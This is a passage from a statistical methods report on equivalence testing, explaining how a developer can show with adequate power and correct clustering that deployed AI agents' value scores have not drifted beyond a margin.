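where $SD_1$ and $SD_2$ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and $r$ is the correlation between partners. With standard deviations of 14 points, a correlation of 0.75 and 100 pairs, the standard error is about 1 point. Two unrelated groups of 100 agents would have a standard error of about 2 points. For unrelated groups, Welch's version of the t-test is the safer choice, because it allows the groups to vary by different amounts, and agents with six weeks of memories will often differ from one another more than fresh copies do.

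### Why both tests must reject

A developer can declare equivalence only if both tests reject. If an agent's honesty score rose by 12 points, with a standard error of 1 point and a margin of 5 points, the lower statistic is 17, which very strongly rules out a loss of 5 points or more. But the upper statistic is +7, and the upper test rejects only when its statistic is well below zero. The agent therefore fails the equivalence test because its score clearly went up.

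The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers correct when any one of several significant results would support the claim, because each extra test adds another chance of error. Declaring equivalence requires both tests to reject. Suppose the true drift is exactly −5 points. Declaring equivalence would then be an error, and it could happen only if the lower test wrongly rejected, which has a probability of 5%. The upper test might also reject, but correctly. Because drift can't be both at or below −5 and at or above +5, at most one test can wrongly reject. Each test can therefore run at the 5% level, and the chance of falsely declaring equivalence stays at or below 5%.

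Lakens works through a replication of a psychology experiment on whether seeing organic food makes people's moral judgments harsher. On a seven-point scale, 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25, and 89 people who had seen organic food averaged 5.22. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two one-sided tests gave test statistics of 3.14 (p = 0.001) and −2.69 (p = 0.004). Researchers normally report only the larger p-value, because if it is below 0.05, so is the other.

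### The same test as a 90% interval

With $t^*$ for the critical value, the lower test rejects when $(d + m)/SE > t^*$. Rearranging gives

$$d - t^* \times SE > -m,$$

and for the upper test

$$d + t^* \times SE < m.$$

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a confidence interval. Since $t^*$ leaves 5% in one tail, the interval leaves out 5% on each side, which makes it a 90% interval. Both tests reject exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margin.

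With a 90% interval, the chance of falsely declaring equivalence is still 5%, because drift can be beyond only one limit. Some readers mistakenly suspect that this is a laxer standard than the usual 95% interval. Using a 95% interval is also legitimate, but it amounts to running each test at 2.5%. Tests at level $\alpha$ correspond to an interval of $1 - 2\alpha$, so Harms and Lakens, who run an example at the 1% level, use a 98% interval.

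The interval also shows which studies could not have passed. With 5 agents and a standard deviation of 10, the interval is 19 points wide, so it can't fit into a 10-point range whatever the average is. With 20 agents, the study passes only if the observed change is within about 1.1 points of zero.

### Five studies and what they support

The invented studies below use a margin of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10. The p-value comes from the ordinary test against zero drift.

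| Agents | Observed change | SE | $t_{\text{lower}}$ | $t_{\text{upper}}$ | 90% interval | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3 | 2.24 | 0.89 | −3.58 | −6.9 to +0.9 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | −1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | −6.00 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 0.32 | Equivalent |
| 400 | −1.5 | 0.50 | 7.00 | −13.00 | −2.3 to −0.7 | 0.003 | Equivalent, with a small loss |
| 100 | −6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −11.00 | −7.7 to −4.3 | below 0.001 | Drift found, equivalence not shown |
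| 100 | −8 | 1.00 | −3.00 | −13.00 | −9.7 to −6.3 | below 0.001 | Drift beyond the margin |

In the 20-agent study that opened this report, the average change of −3 points lies inside the margin. The lower test, however, has a p-value of 0.19, so the developer can rule out a gain of 5 points but not a loss of 5.

With 100 agents and a change of −1 point, the developer can write that any drift in this value is smaller than 5 points in either direction, but not that there was no drift, because a loss of 2 points also fits the data.

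The study with 400 agents, like the earlier one with 80, finds a loss and shows that it is too small to matter. A report should give both findings. The mood experiment from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the same two results with 200 people per group, if half a scale point is the smallest difference that matters. The researchers can narrowly exclude a drop of that size (p = 0.048), but they can't with only 15 people per group (p = 0.33).

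A change of −6 among 100 agents is the result most likely to cause an argument. The agents have drifted, and the estimated loss exceeds the 5 points the developer said would be acceptable. But the interval reaches up to −4.3, so the true loss may be slightly less than 5 points, and the data don't show whether it is acceptable. The developer can't claim stability, and would be unwise to keep the agent in service while waiting for certainty.

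To show that drift exceeds the margin, the developer runs a minimum-effect test. Its null hypothesis is the claim that the equivalence test is used to support, that drift lies within the margin. For a loss, the statistic is again $t_{\text{lower}}$, but it must now fall below −1.66. A change of −6 gives a statistic of −1.00 and a p-value of 0.16. A change of −8 gives −3.00 and a p-value of 0.002, and the whole 90% interval lies below −5. Only this last study supports the claim that the agent has changed by more than its users can accept.

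### When only deterioration matters

A non-inferiority test is the lower test alone. All five studies above would have the same result under this test, because each observed change was negative and the lower limit determined the result.

The tests can give different results when scores rise. If 100 agents gain 4 points on average, the lower statistic is 9 and the upper statistic is −1. The developer can say that the value did not get worse by 5 points or more. But the 90% interval runs from +2.3 to +5.7, which extends past the 5-point margin, so the developer can't say that the value stayed stable. Choosing the one-sided version after seeing a gain would hide the failure of the upper test, so the analysis plan should name the test before anyone collects data.

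### Yes-or-no answers to the same questions

Many value tests score each answer as aligned or not, and both versions of the agent answer the same questions. The change in score then comes only from questions on which the versions differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the reference answered in the aligned way, $c$ the number that only the used agent did, and $N$ the total. Then

$$d = \frac{c - b}{N}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b + c}{N} - \left(\frac{c - b}{N}\right)^2\right]}.$$

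The fraction $(b + c)/N$ is the discordance rate, the share of questions on which the two versions get different scores in either direction.

In another invented case, the reference gives 820 aligned answers to 1,000 dilemmas and the used agent gives 810. The used agent lost 50 aligned answers and gained 40, so the change is −1 point, the discordance rate is 9% and the standard error is 0.95 points. The 90% interval, from −2.6 to +0.6, fits within a margin of 5 points but not within a margin of 2. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval nearly twice as wide. Pairing helps less as more answers change. At a discordance rate of about 30%, the two versions would agree no more often than expected by chance at these scores, and pairing would gain almost nothing.

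Two mistakes are common with data of this kind. The first is to treat a nonsignificant result from McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, as evidence of stability. The test compares $b$ with $c$ and gives a p-value of about 0.29 here, which is only a failure to find a difference. The second is to rely on the standard error formula when very few answers change. If the versions agree on all 200 questions, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. With so few discordant answers, the developer should use an exact or score-based interval, which has a sensible width even when $b$ and $c$ are both zero.

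The calculation also treats each question as independent. Because it uses only one run of each version, it supports a claim about those two runs on questions of this type. A claim about deployed agents in general needs many runs.

### Resampling whole runs or whole questions

When each agent answers many questions, or when the scores are far from normally distributed, the analyst can use a bootstrap to calculate the interval. The analyst resamples the observed data with replacement, calculates the average change, and repeats this several thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these averages form a 90% interval, which the analyst compares with the margin as before.

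The result can depend on whether the analyst resamples answers or agents. Suppose the 20 agents that lost 3 points on average had each answered 100 questions, and a fifth of the 2,000 answers had changed. Resampling single answers gives a standard error of about 1 point and a 90% interval from −4.6 to −1.4, so the study passes the equivalence test. But the agents have different histories, and answers from one agent tend to change together, so the data contain far less information than 2,000 independent answers would. Resampling whole agents, with all their answers, gives an interval of roughly −6.6 to +0.6, and the study correctly fails.

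Even that interval is slightly too narrow, because the basic bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are few units. The t-distribution formula gave an interval of −6.9 to +0.9. If several agents share a user or a memory store, the analyst has to resample the whole group.

If the claim extends to situations beyond the ones on the list, the analyst also has to resample questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. If the claim covers both other agents and other questions, the analyst resamples both. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which compares how older and newer models grade the same research proposals, resamples whole proposals because several scores for one proposal are not independent evidence.

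### A claim about several values

To claim that several values all stayed stable, the company needs every value to pass, so it can test each one at 5% without correction, for the same reason that it could run two uncorrected tests on a single value. If at least one value has drifted beyond its margin, the company can make the false claim only if that value wrongly passes its test, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

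Suppose the customer-service company from the previous section gets these 90% intervals: −0.05 to +0.03 points for protecting records, −1.4 to +0.8 for honesty about faults, −0.9 to +4.6 for declining harmful requests, and −3 to +2 for following style preferences. The interval for declining harmful requests extends past the largest tolerable gain of 4 points, so the company can't claim that the agent's values stayed stable, even though the other three intervals are within their limits.

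The company might want to publish the three successes instead. Each value that passes would then produce its own claim, so testing more values would raise the chance of a false one. If four independent values had all drifted to exactly their margins, the chance of at least one falsely passing would be 19%. With 20 values, it would be 64%. A company that intends to report whichever values pass should divide the 5% error rate among all the values it tests. For four values, each test runs at 1.25%, which means comparing a 97.5% interval with the margin.

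Requiring every value to pass makes it harder for honest developers to show that a stable agent is stable. If each of four independent tests has 80% power, an agent with four stable values passes all of them only 41% of the time.

### When nobody fixed a margin in advance

Teams often decide to claim stability only after collecting their data. They can still report an exclusion bound, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For the five studies above, the bounds are 6.9, 2.7, 2.3, 7.7 and 9.7 points. The second and third studies would be informative to a user who could tolerate a shift of 3 points, but none would be sufficient for a user who could tolerate only 2 points.

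*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gives a careful example of the wording. The study is relevant here because replacing a language model that grades an agent's answers can look like drift in the agent. One newer model graded research proposals about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than its predecessor. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and a value test with such a grader could show stable results while measuring hardly anything.

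The researchers then tested possible explanations for the gap between old and new graders, fixing the analysis plan for each stage before collecting its data. When both versions received the same background facts, the gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations, and the 95% interval included zero. They report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more. They do not claim that the facts made no difference, because nobody had specified a smallest effect of interest beforehand.

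In another test, they checked whether, for one pair of models, an accurate list of a proposal's defects narrowed the gap more than a list taken from a different proposal. The estimate was −0.082, not much farther from zero than 0.060, but with only 33 proposals the exclusion bound was 0.427. The paper calls this result inconclusive because no reasonable margin would be that wide. Reporting "no significant effect" would have made the two findings look alike.

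*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) examines what happens when researchers use a bound of the observed 90% interval to set the margin. If the interval runs from −0.2 to +0.5, they can set the margin at 0.51 and declare equivalence. Because this works on any dataset, the procedure also declares equivalence whenever the claim is false, so its error rate is 100% instead of 5%. In simulations, the error rate rose with the correlation between the margin and the data.

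Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a margin can be chosen at any time if it is independent of the data, and that fixing it early is the easiest way to guarantee this. In one of their examples from drug regulation, the makers of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, had not specified a non-inferiority margin. The FDA's reviewer still accepted non-inferiority, because the agency already used a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points for insulins and the interval ended at 0.3. In another example, two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met a margin of 2 percentage points that the investigators had set in advance. An FDA advisory committee judged that margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly over possible liver damage. An agent developer who forgot to set a margin could likewise take one from a customer contract signed before the study, but not from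 a colleague who has seen the results.

European regulators have said that a company may accept a narrower margin than it planned if the data fit within it, but may not widen the margin to fit the data. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this encourages companies to start with the widest margin they can get away with. They also note that an identical second study would have only about a 50% chance of passing the narrowest margin the first could have passed. If the true drift is −1 point and that margin was 2.7 points, the average in a repeat is as likely to fall below −1 as above it, and any average below −1 pushes the interval past the margin.

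Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, defend the bound. They accept that it can't serve as a margin in a test with a controlled error rate, but consider that irrelevant. If the analyst fixed the confidence level in advance, the true effect lies within the bound with at least the stated probability, which is 95% for a bound from a 90% interval, again because drift can exceed only one side. A decision-maker can translate the bound into harm. If an agent makes 10,000 relevant decisions a month and each lost point means one more harmful decision in every hundred, a bound of 2.7 points means at most about 270 extra harmful decisions a month. A result of "equivalent at 5 points" would have shown only that the number was below 500.

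The guarantee fails if the analyst calculates bounds at several confidence levels and picks the one that looks best. Koobs and Koning address this problem with e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. E-values produce a curve of bounds that readers can choose from afterwards, under a modified guarantee that averages the error over the level chosen. Fixing one level in advance is simpler for a single study.

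More broadly, they recommend abandoning tests against fixed margins, arguing that practical losses rarely depend on one threshold. That seems right for a published result that many people will use for different purposes, but a company deciding whether to withdraw an agent does face a single threshold.

### Bayesian alternatives

The two one-sided tests control how often a developer would wrongly claim stability over many studies. They do not give the probability that this agent stayed stable. Bayesian methods do, but they require an extra assumption called a prior, which is a probability distribution for drift stated before seeing the data. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution. Harms and Lakens note that researchers can use both approaches on the same data.

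One Bayesian method uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), another name for the equivalence margin. The analyst finds the 95% highest density interval, which contains the most credible values of drift, together holding 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst accepts equivalence if this interval lies entirely inside the ROPE, rejects it if the interval lies entirely outside, and otherwise leaves the question undecided.

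With a flat prior, which treats all values of drift as equally likely, this interval has practically the same limits as a 95% confidence interval, so the ROPE method is stricter than the two one-sided tests (TOST). The study with 80 agents and a loss of 3 points passed TOST because its 90% interval ended at −4.9. Its 95% interval ends at −5.2, so the ROPE method is inconclusive. But an analyst whose prior puts drift near zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points, gets a highest density interval from about −4.7 to −0.6 and accepts equivalence.

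A Bayes factor measures how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. For equivalence, it is the posterior odds that drift lies within the margin, divided by the prior odds. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) shows that analysts can calculate this factor from the posterior samples that standard Bayesian software produces.

The 20 agents with a loss of 3 points show how sharply it can disagree with TOST. Suppose the prior for drift is a normal distribution centered on zero, and treat the standard deviation of the changes as known. The Bayes factor in favor of equivalence then depends on how wide the prior is:

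| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability of drift within 5 points, before the data | The same probability after the data | Bayes factor for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 90% | 96% | 2.3 |
| 10 points | 38% | 84% | 8.3 |
| 20 points | 20% | 82% | 18.5 |

Many researchers treat a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. An analyst who had expected large drift would therefore count the study as strong evidence of equivalence, even though its TOST result was inconclusive. The two wider priors lead to almost the same posterior probability of equivalence, but the Bayes factor measures the change from prior to posterior, so it is larger for an analyst who started from 20% than for one who started from 38%. None of these analysts can rule out a loss of 5 points, which still has a probability of between 4% and 18% given the data.

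Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared the three methods in a simulation study, *Decisions about equivalence* (2023, preprint 2021), and recommended relying more on the Bayes factor. At typical thresholds, the Bayes factor recognized equivalence more often than the other methods, but it also falsely declared equivalence more often. In *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, Campbell and Gustafson (2021) repeated the entire simulation after adjusting the three methods to the same maximum rate of false declarations. They found that the methods then missed true equivalence almost equally often, and concluded that performance gives no reason to prefer one of them.

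In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues replied that this matters little in practice because researchers don't adjust the methods that way. Göppert, Meyen and Franz have since revisited the comparison in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, treating undecided results as a separate category.

In the example with 20 agents, suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 10 points and the rule declares equivalence whenever the Bayes factor exceeds 3. If the true loss were exactly 5 points, this rule would declare the agents stable about 39% of the time, compared with 5% for TOST. Raising the threshold to about 34 lowers the error rate to 5%, and the rule then declares equivalence for exactly the same results as TOST. Campbell and Gustafson are therefore right that the Bayes factor's apparent advantage came from tolerating more false declarations,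 although hardly anyone uses a threshold of 34, as Linde and colleagues correctly point out.

The 39% matters more to a stability claim than the method's name, because users bear the harm when a developer wrongly declares an agent stable. Developers who prefer a Bayes factor should publish the prior and simulate how often their decision rule would pass an agent whose drift equals the equivalence margin.

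## How many agents and questions a stability claim needs

With a margin of 5 points, the earlier study with 20 agents could pass the equivalence test only if the observed change was within about 1.1 points of zero. Even if there were no true drift, only about 39% of such studies would pass. A power calculation before the study gives the number of agents needed to make passing likely.

### Deriving the number of agents

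Suppose each used agent has a partner in the reference condition, so that the standard error of the average change is $SD/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ agents. In a large study, the 90% interval fits inside the margin when the observed change $d$ is more than 1.645 standard errors from both limits:

$$|d| < m - 1.645 \times SE.$$

If true drift is zero, the observed change falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time, because 10% of a normal distribution lies beyond 1.282 on each side. The study therefore has 80% power when the room left inside the margin, $m - 1.645 \times SE$, equals $1.282 \times SE$. Substituting $SD/\sqrt{n}$ for the standard error and solving for $n$ gives

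$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times SD}{m}\right)^2.$$

For 90% power, 1.645 takes the place of 1.282. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives these numbers:

| Margin | Agents for 80% power | Agents for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 35 | 44 |
| 2 points | 215 | 271 |
| 1 point | 857 | 1,083 |
| 0.5 points | 3,426 | 4,329 |

Lakens's table for unrelated groups leads to the same figures. It lists 1,713 people per group for a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, and a paired study needs half that many pairs. Small studies need one or two more agents than the formula gives, because the t-distribution has larger critical values.

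The customer-service company from the earlier sections has a margin of 2 points for honesty, so it needs 215 agents. Its margin of 0.1 points for protecting customer records would require more than 85,000 agents at the same standard deviation, and the company needs a different method for lapses that rare.

The company also wants four values to pass together, so 80% power for each test is not enough. At 95% power, a stable value fails its test at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of four stable values fails is at most 20%, however the four results are related. At a margin of 2 points, 95% power requires 325 agents, compared with 215 for 80% power. The same agents can answer the questions about all four values.

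### A small real drift raises the price

The formula assumes that true drift is exactly zero, which is the most favorable case. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the agents have really lost 1 point. They are stable by the developer's own definition, but the observed change now varies around −1, and only 1 point separates it from the lower limit. The study has to resolve that remaining distance:

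$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times SD}{m - |\text{drift}|}\right)^2.$$

This gives 619 agents. The approximation works when drift is far enough from zero that only one limit matters. For smaller drifts, Lakens notes that the analyst has to calculate the sample size iteratively, adding up the chances of failing at either limit. The table shows results for a margin of 2 points and a standard deviation of 10.

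| True drift, in either direction | Agents for 80% power | Chance that a study with 215 agents passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 215 | 80% |
| 0.5 points | 280 | 69% |
| 1 point | 619 | 43% |
| 1.5 points | 2,474 | 18% |

If drift equals the margin, no number of agents is enough, and the chance of passing stays at 5%.

Planning for zero drift risks an inconclusive study if six weeks of use changed the average score. A more cautious developer chooses a small loss that the study should still be able to certify as stable and plans the number of agents around it. If a loss of half a point would not be surprising, 280 agents is the better target. Testing the extra 65 agents takes much less work than repeating the study.

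### Why the constant is 1.282 when drift is zero

Sample-size formulas for ordinary significance tests use 0.842 for 80% power, because 20% of a standard normal distribution lies above 0.842. The same value is correct for a non-inferiority test, where a stable agent can fail only at the lower limit. With a margin of 2 points, this test needs 155 agents.

A stable agent in an equivalence test can fail at either limit. If the developer uses 0.842 in the sample-size formula, 20% of studies fail at the lower limit and another 20% at the upper one, so the power is 60%. This mistake is easy to make because the formula looks the same and the result is plausible. A developer who runs 155 agents expecting 80% power has a 40% chance of an inconclusive result, twice what they planned for.

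*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) appears to make this slip. The paper calculates how many test questions it takes to show that a language model scores as well as the original after its weights are compressed to save memory. The formula assumes a true difference of zero and 80% power but uses 0.842. An appendix justifies 1.645, the correct constant for the two one-sided tests, but doesn't discuss 0.842.

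Using 1.282 raises every sample size in the paper by about 39%. In its leading example, the 2,730 questions needed for a margin of 2 points become about 3,780. With this correction, ruling out a difference takes about 9% more questions than detecting one of the same size, whereas the paper says it takes fewer. The equivalence formula multiplies the variance by $(1.645 + 1.282)^2 = 8.56$, and the detection formula multiplies it by $(1.960 + 0.842)^2 = 7.85$. Lakens likewise notes that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples.

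### How many yes-or-no questions

Singh's main planning result does not depend on the constant. When both versions of a model answer the same questions and each answer is right or wrong, the number of questions depends on the discordance rate. Each question contributes a change of −1, 0 or +1. If losses and gains are equally common, the variance of these changes is simply the discordance rate, $p_d$. The formula becomes

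$$n = p_d \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{m}\right)^2,$$

with the margin as a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02. The earlier example of 1,000 dilemmas had a discordance rate of 9%. To show equivalence within 2 points at that rate takes about 1,930 dilemmas, which explains why the interval from 1,000 dilemmas did not fit.

To find typical discordance rates, Singh collected public records of individual answers for 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, with models ranging from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the median discordance rate for each of four tests and for all comparisons together, along with the number of questions needed for a margin of 2 points.

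| Test | Discordance rate | Questions, as published | Questions for true 80% power | Saving from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 | 14.7 times |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 | 9.7 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 | 2.3 times |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 | 3.6 times |
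| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 | 4.2 times |

The last column compares the paired calculation with one that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples. Overall, pairing cut the required sample size about fourfold. The correction changes both calculations by the same factor, so it doesn't affect that ratio.

The original models typically answered 37% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 49% on MMLU. Although GPQA is harder, it needs only about a third as many questions. Two versions of a model that fail on the same hard questions agree with each other, and that agreement makes the comparison precise. Similarly, testing stability can take fewer agonizing dilemmas than mild ones if the agent resolves the agonizing ones the same way every time.

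These rates describe the effects of compression, not of accumulated memory, so a developer can't copy them into a study of agents. Random sampling of answers also creates disagreement. An agent that takes the honest option in a dilemma 80% of the time will give different answers in 32% of pairs of attempts, even without drift. The developer should therefore run the reference twice on the planned questions. The discordance rate between those runs is roughly the minimum to expect when comparing the reference with a used agent.

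Identical scores do not reduce the number of questions needed. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two still differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. At that discordance rate, showing equivalence within 2 points would take more than 7,300 questions. Few public evaluations had close to enough questions. Only 121 of the comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points, and about 71% showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

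### What counts as one independent unit

More questions can't remove every source of uncertainty. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two compression methods that use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model, repeating the comparison with five different samples. For one model with 8 billion parameters, which answered all 14,042 MMLU questions each time, the result ranged from a 4.7-point lead for one method to a 1.8-point lead for the other. With that many questions, each comparison was fairly precise for the two compressed models in it, but it gave little indication of what another text sample would produce.

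Agents with different histories create the same problem, so the earlier bootstrap had to resample whole agents. The independent unit is then the whole agent run, meaning that one run's results do not depend on another's.

The design effect measures how much information the developer loses when many answers come from the same agent. For $n$ answers per agent, it is

$$DE = 1 + (n - 1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the single-answer changes that comes from differences between agents. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

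Suppose $\rho = 0.1$ and the developer can collect 10,000 answers. With 10 agents answering 1,000 questions each, the design effect is 100.9, so the answers are worth about 99 independent ones. With 100 agents and 100 questions each, the design effect is 10.9 and the answers are worth about 917. With 1,000 agents and 10 questions each, they are worth about 5,260. Each agent's answers can be worth at most $1/\rho = 10$ independent ones, so ten agents can never provide the equivalent of more than 100, however many questions they answer.

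Repeating the same questions adds even less. *Socio-Foundation* (2026) evaluated one fixed model five times on 1,300 test cases and correctly describes the result as 6,500 evaluations of 1,300 cases, not 6,500 independent cases. Ecologists call the mistake of treating repeated measurements as independent "pseudoreplication", which Stuart Hurlbert examined in a 1984 paper on field experiments. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses the corresponding problem in language model evaluations by calculating standard errors from clusters of related questions.

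Clustering among test scenarios is easy to overlook. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer disclose private information inappropriately. A search program developed its 117 scenarios from 28 handwritten starting tasks, so many are variations on the same situation. If $\rho$ were 0.3 within a starting task, the 117 scenarios would be worth about 60 independent ones. Goel and Gurevych calculate that 117 scenarios can detect a difference of 11.7 points with 80% power, but this figure applies to comparing one group with a fixed value. Comparing two unrelated groups would require a difference of about 16 points. The study's scenarios are paired, so the detectable difference depends on the discordance rate, which is how often the two outcomes in a pair differ. At a rate of 10%, even 117 independent scenarios could support an equivalence margin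 no narrower than 8.6 points. Goel and Gurevych rightly report their non-significant comparisons as non-significant and do not claim equivalence.

### Agents, questions and repeated answers

A developer who has to choose between more agents, more questions and more repetitions can split the variance of the average change into three terms:

$$\text{Var}(d) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{A \times Q \times K}.$$

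Here $A$ is the number of agents, $Q$ the number of questions and $K$ the number of times each agent answers each question. The first term reflects real differences in drift between agents, the second reflects differences in drift between questions, and the third reflects randomness in single answers. Increasing $K$ reduces only the third term. If agents also react differently to particular questions, there is a fourth term, which shrinks as $A \times Q$ grows but does not depend on $K$.

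Consider first a claim about the questions on the list, which removes the question term. Suppose, with invented figures, that true drift varies between agents with a standard deviation of 6 points. The change in a single answer has a standard deviation of 40 points, about what a discordance rate of 16% implies. The standard deviation of each agent's average change, the SD in the planning formula, then depends on the number of questions:

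| Questions per agent | SD of the agents' changes | Agents for a margin of 2 points | Total answers from used agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 215 | 5,375 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 112 | 11,200 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 86 | 34,400 |
| Unlimited | 6.0 | 78 | Unlimited |

The standard deviation of 10 points in the earlier examples could therefore have come from a short questionnaire. A longer one nearly halves the number of agents needed, but adding questions beyond 100 helps little because most of the remaining variation comes from real differences between agents. Those differences keep the number needed at 78 or more, however long the questionnaire is.

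If preparing one agent costs $c$ times as much as asking one question, the cheapest design asks each agent about $\sqrt{c} \times \sigma_R/\sigma_A$ questions. With the figures above and a cost ratio of 100, that is 67 questions for each of 129 agents. If thousands of agents are already in service and the developer pays only for the questions, asking many agents a few questions each is cheaper.

The standard error must include the question term again when the claim covers situations that are not on the list. Suppose drift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 100 questions, this term alone gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but a margin of 2 points requires a standard error of at most 0.68. The developer therefore needs at least 309 different questions, however many agents take part. With 400 questions the study needs 374 agents, and with 1,000 questions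 it needs 117.

In this example, a claim about agents and situations in general therefore requires more than 100,000 answers, while a claim about only the listed questions requires a few thousand. Both claims can be useful, but a developer who runs the smaller study should state the narrower claim.

### Copies that influence one another

So far, each agent has had its own history, but many systems let agents exchange messages, so one agent's drift can cause another's. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of eight copies of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with the same instructions and settings. Each copy received a private brief about how to divide a budget, and half the group got a different brief from the other half.

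In one condition, the copies talked in pairs with members of their own half for 30 rounds. In another, they received the briefs but never talked. Every copy completed a ten-question personality inventory, with no questions about the budget, at the start and the end. In two budget scenarios, the talking copies' answers moved by 1.68 and 1.63 points, summed across five traits, while the silent copies' answers moved by 0.76 and 0.71. Zheng and colleagues compared the averages of eight groups that talked and five that didn't in each scenario, and found p-values of 0.0008 and 0.0039.

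Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one replicate, however many agents it contains. The measured correlations support that rule less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Copies that talked moved more on average, which shows that talking changed them but not that copies in the same group moved by similar amounts. Among the copies that talked, the intraclass correlation for the size of the movement was −0.08 in one scenario and 0.03 in the other, giving design effects of 1.00 and 1.24. The largest design effect in the paper, 1.91, comes from copies that never talked.

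Copies that reasoned alone for as many calls as the copies that talked also changed their answers, by 1.45 and 1.43 points. It is unclear from the data whether conversation had any additional effect.

Treating the copies as independent would still be risky. Eight groups are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. There were also signs that the copies influenced each other, since the wording of their beliefs about the budget became more alike within each half of a group as the rounds went on. A developer can't know in advance that a shared conversation will leave values uncorrelated.

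Using the group as the unit also requires few extra agents when the dependence turns out to be weak. The developer calculates one average change per group and puts the standard deviation of those averages into the planning formula. With eight agents per group, a standard deviation of 10 points between single agents, and a margin of 2 points, the study needs 27 groups (216 agents) if the agents are independent, 46 groups if $\rho = 0.1$, and 215 groups if all eight copies in a group always drift together. Once the groups have run, the developer doesn't have to assume a value for $\rho$, because the spread between groups already reflects the dependence.

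For five further models, Zheng and colleagues initially ran three groups per condition, which is too few for a permutation test to find a significant difference in any one model. The test compares the observed difference with the differences produced by every possible way of assigning the groups to the two conditions. Six groups split evenly allow only 20 assignments, so however large the effect, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

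### Where the variance figures come from

The planning formula requires a standard deviation, which the developer has to estimate before the main study. A pilot study is the best source because it uses the developer's own agents, questions and settings. It should include used agents and their reference partners, because fresh copies alone can't show how much drift varies between agents. If each pilot agent answers some questions more than once, the developer can also separate differences between agents from noise in single answers.

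However, a pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If 20 pilot agents give a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 7.6 to 14.6. For a margin of 2 points, the main study could need from 124 to 457 agents. A cautious plan uses a value that the true standard deviation exceeds only one time in five. Here that value is 11.8 points, which raises the number of agents from 215 to about 297.

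Repeated runs of an unchanged agent take fewer resources and measure the minimum noise, which would remain even if no agent had drifted. The developer can also use them to try out the planned test, which should usually pass when the reference is compared with itself. If it often fails, the study is too small even before accounting for real differences between agents.

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant published figures for values in *Agent-ValueBench*. They built 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to act on one of two conflicting values, such as care and loyalty, while using tools. A language model grades the agent's recorded actions. When they repeated samples of the tasks with the same agents, the value scores had an average standard deviation of 0.31 on a ten-point scale. Regrading the same recorded actions produced a standard deviation of only about 0.12, so most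 of the variation came from the agents' conduct.

This noise is large compared with the differences between models. Across 14 models, average scores on one set of moral values ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27. Those averages combine several values, so they are steadier than a score for a single value, but one run would be a poor basis for a claim about a small shift. Repeated runs agreed in 90.6% of cases on which of the two values the agent favored. If we treat the remaining 9.4% as a discordance rate, a test with a margin of 2 points would need about 2,000 tasks.

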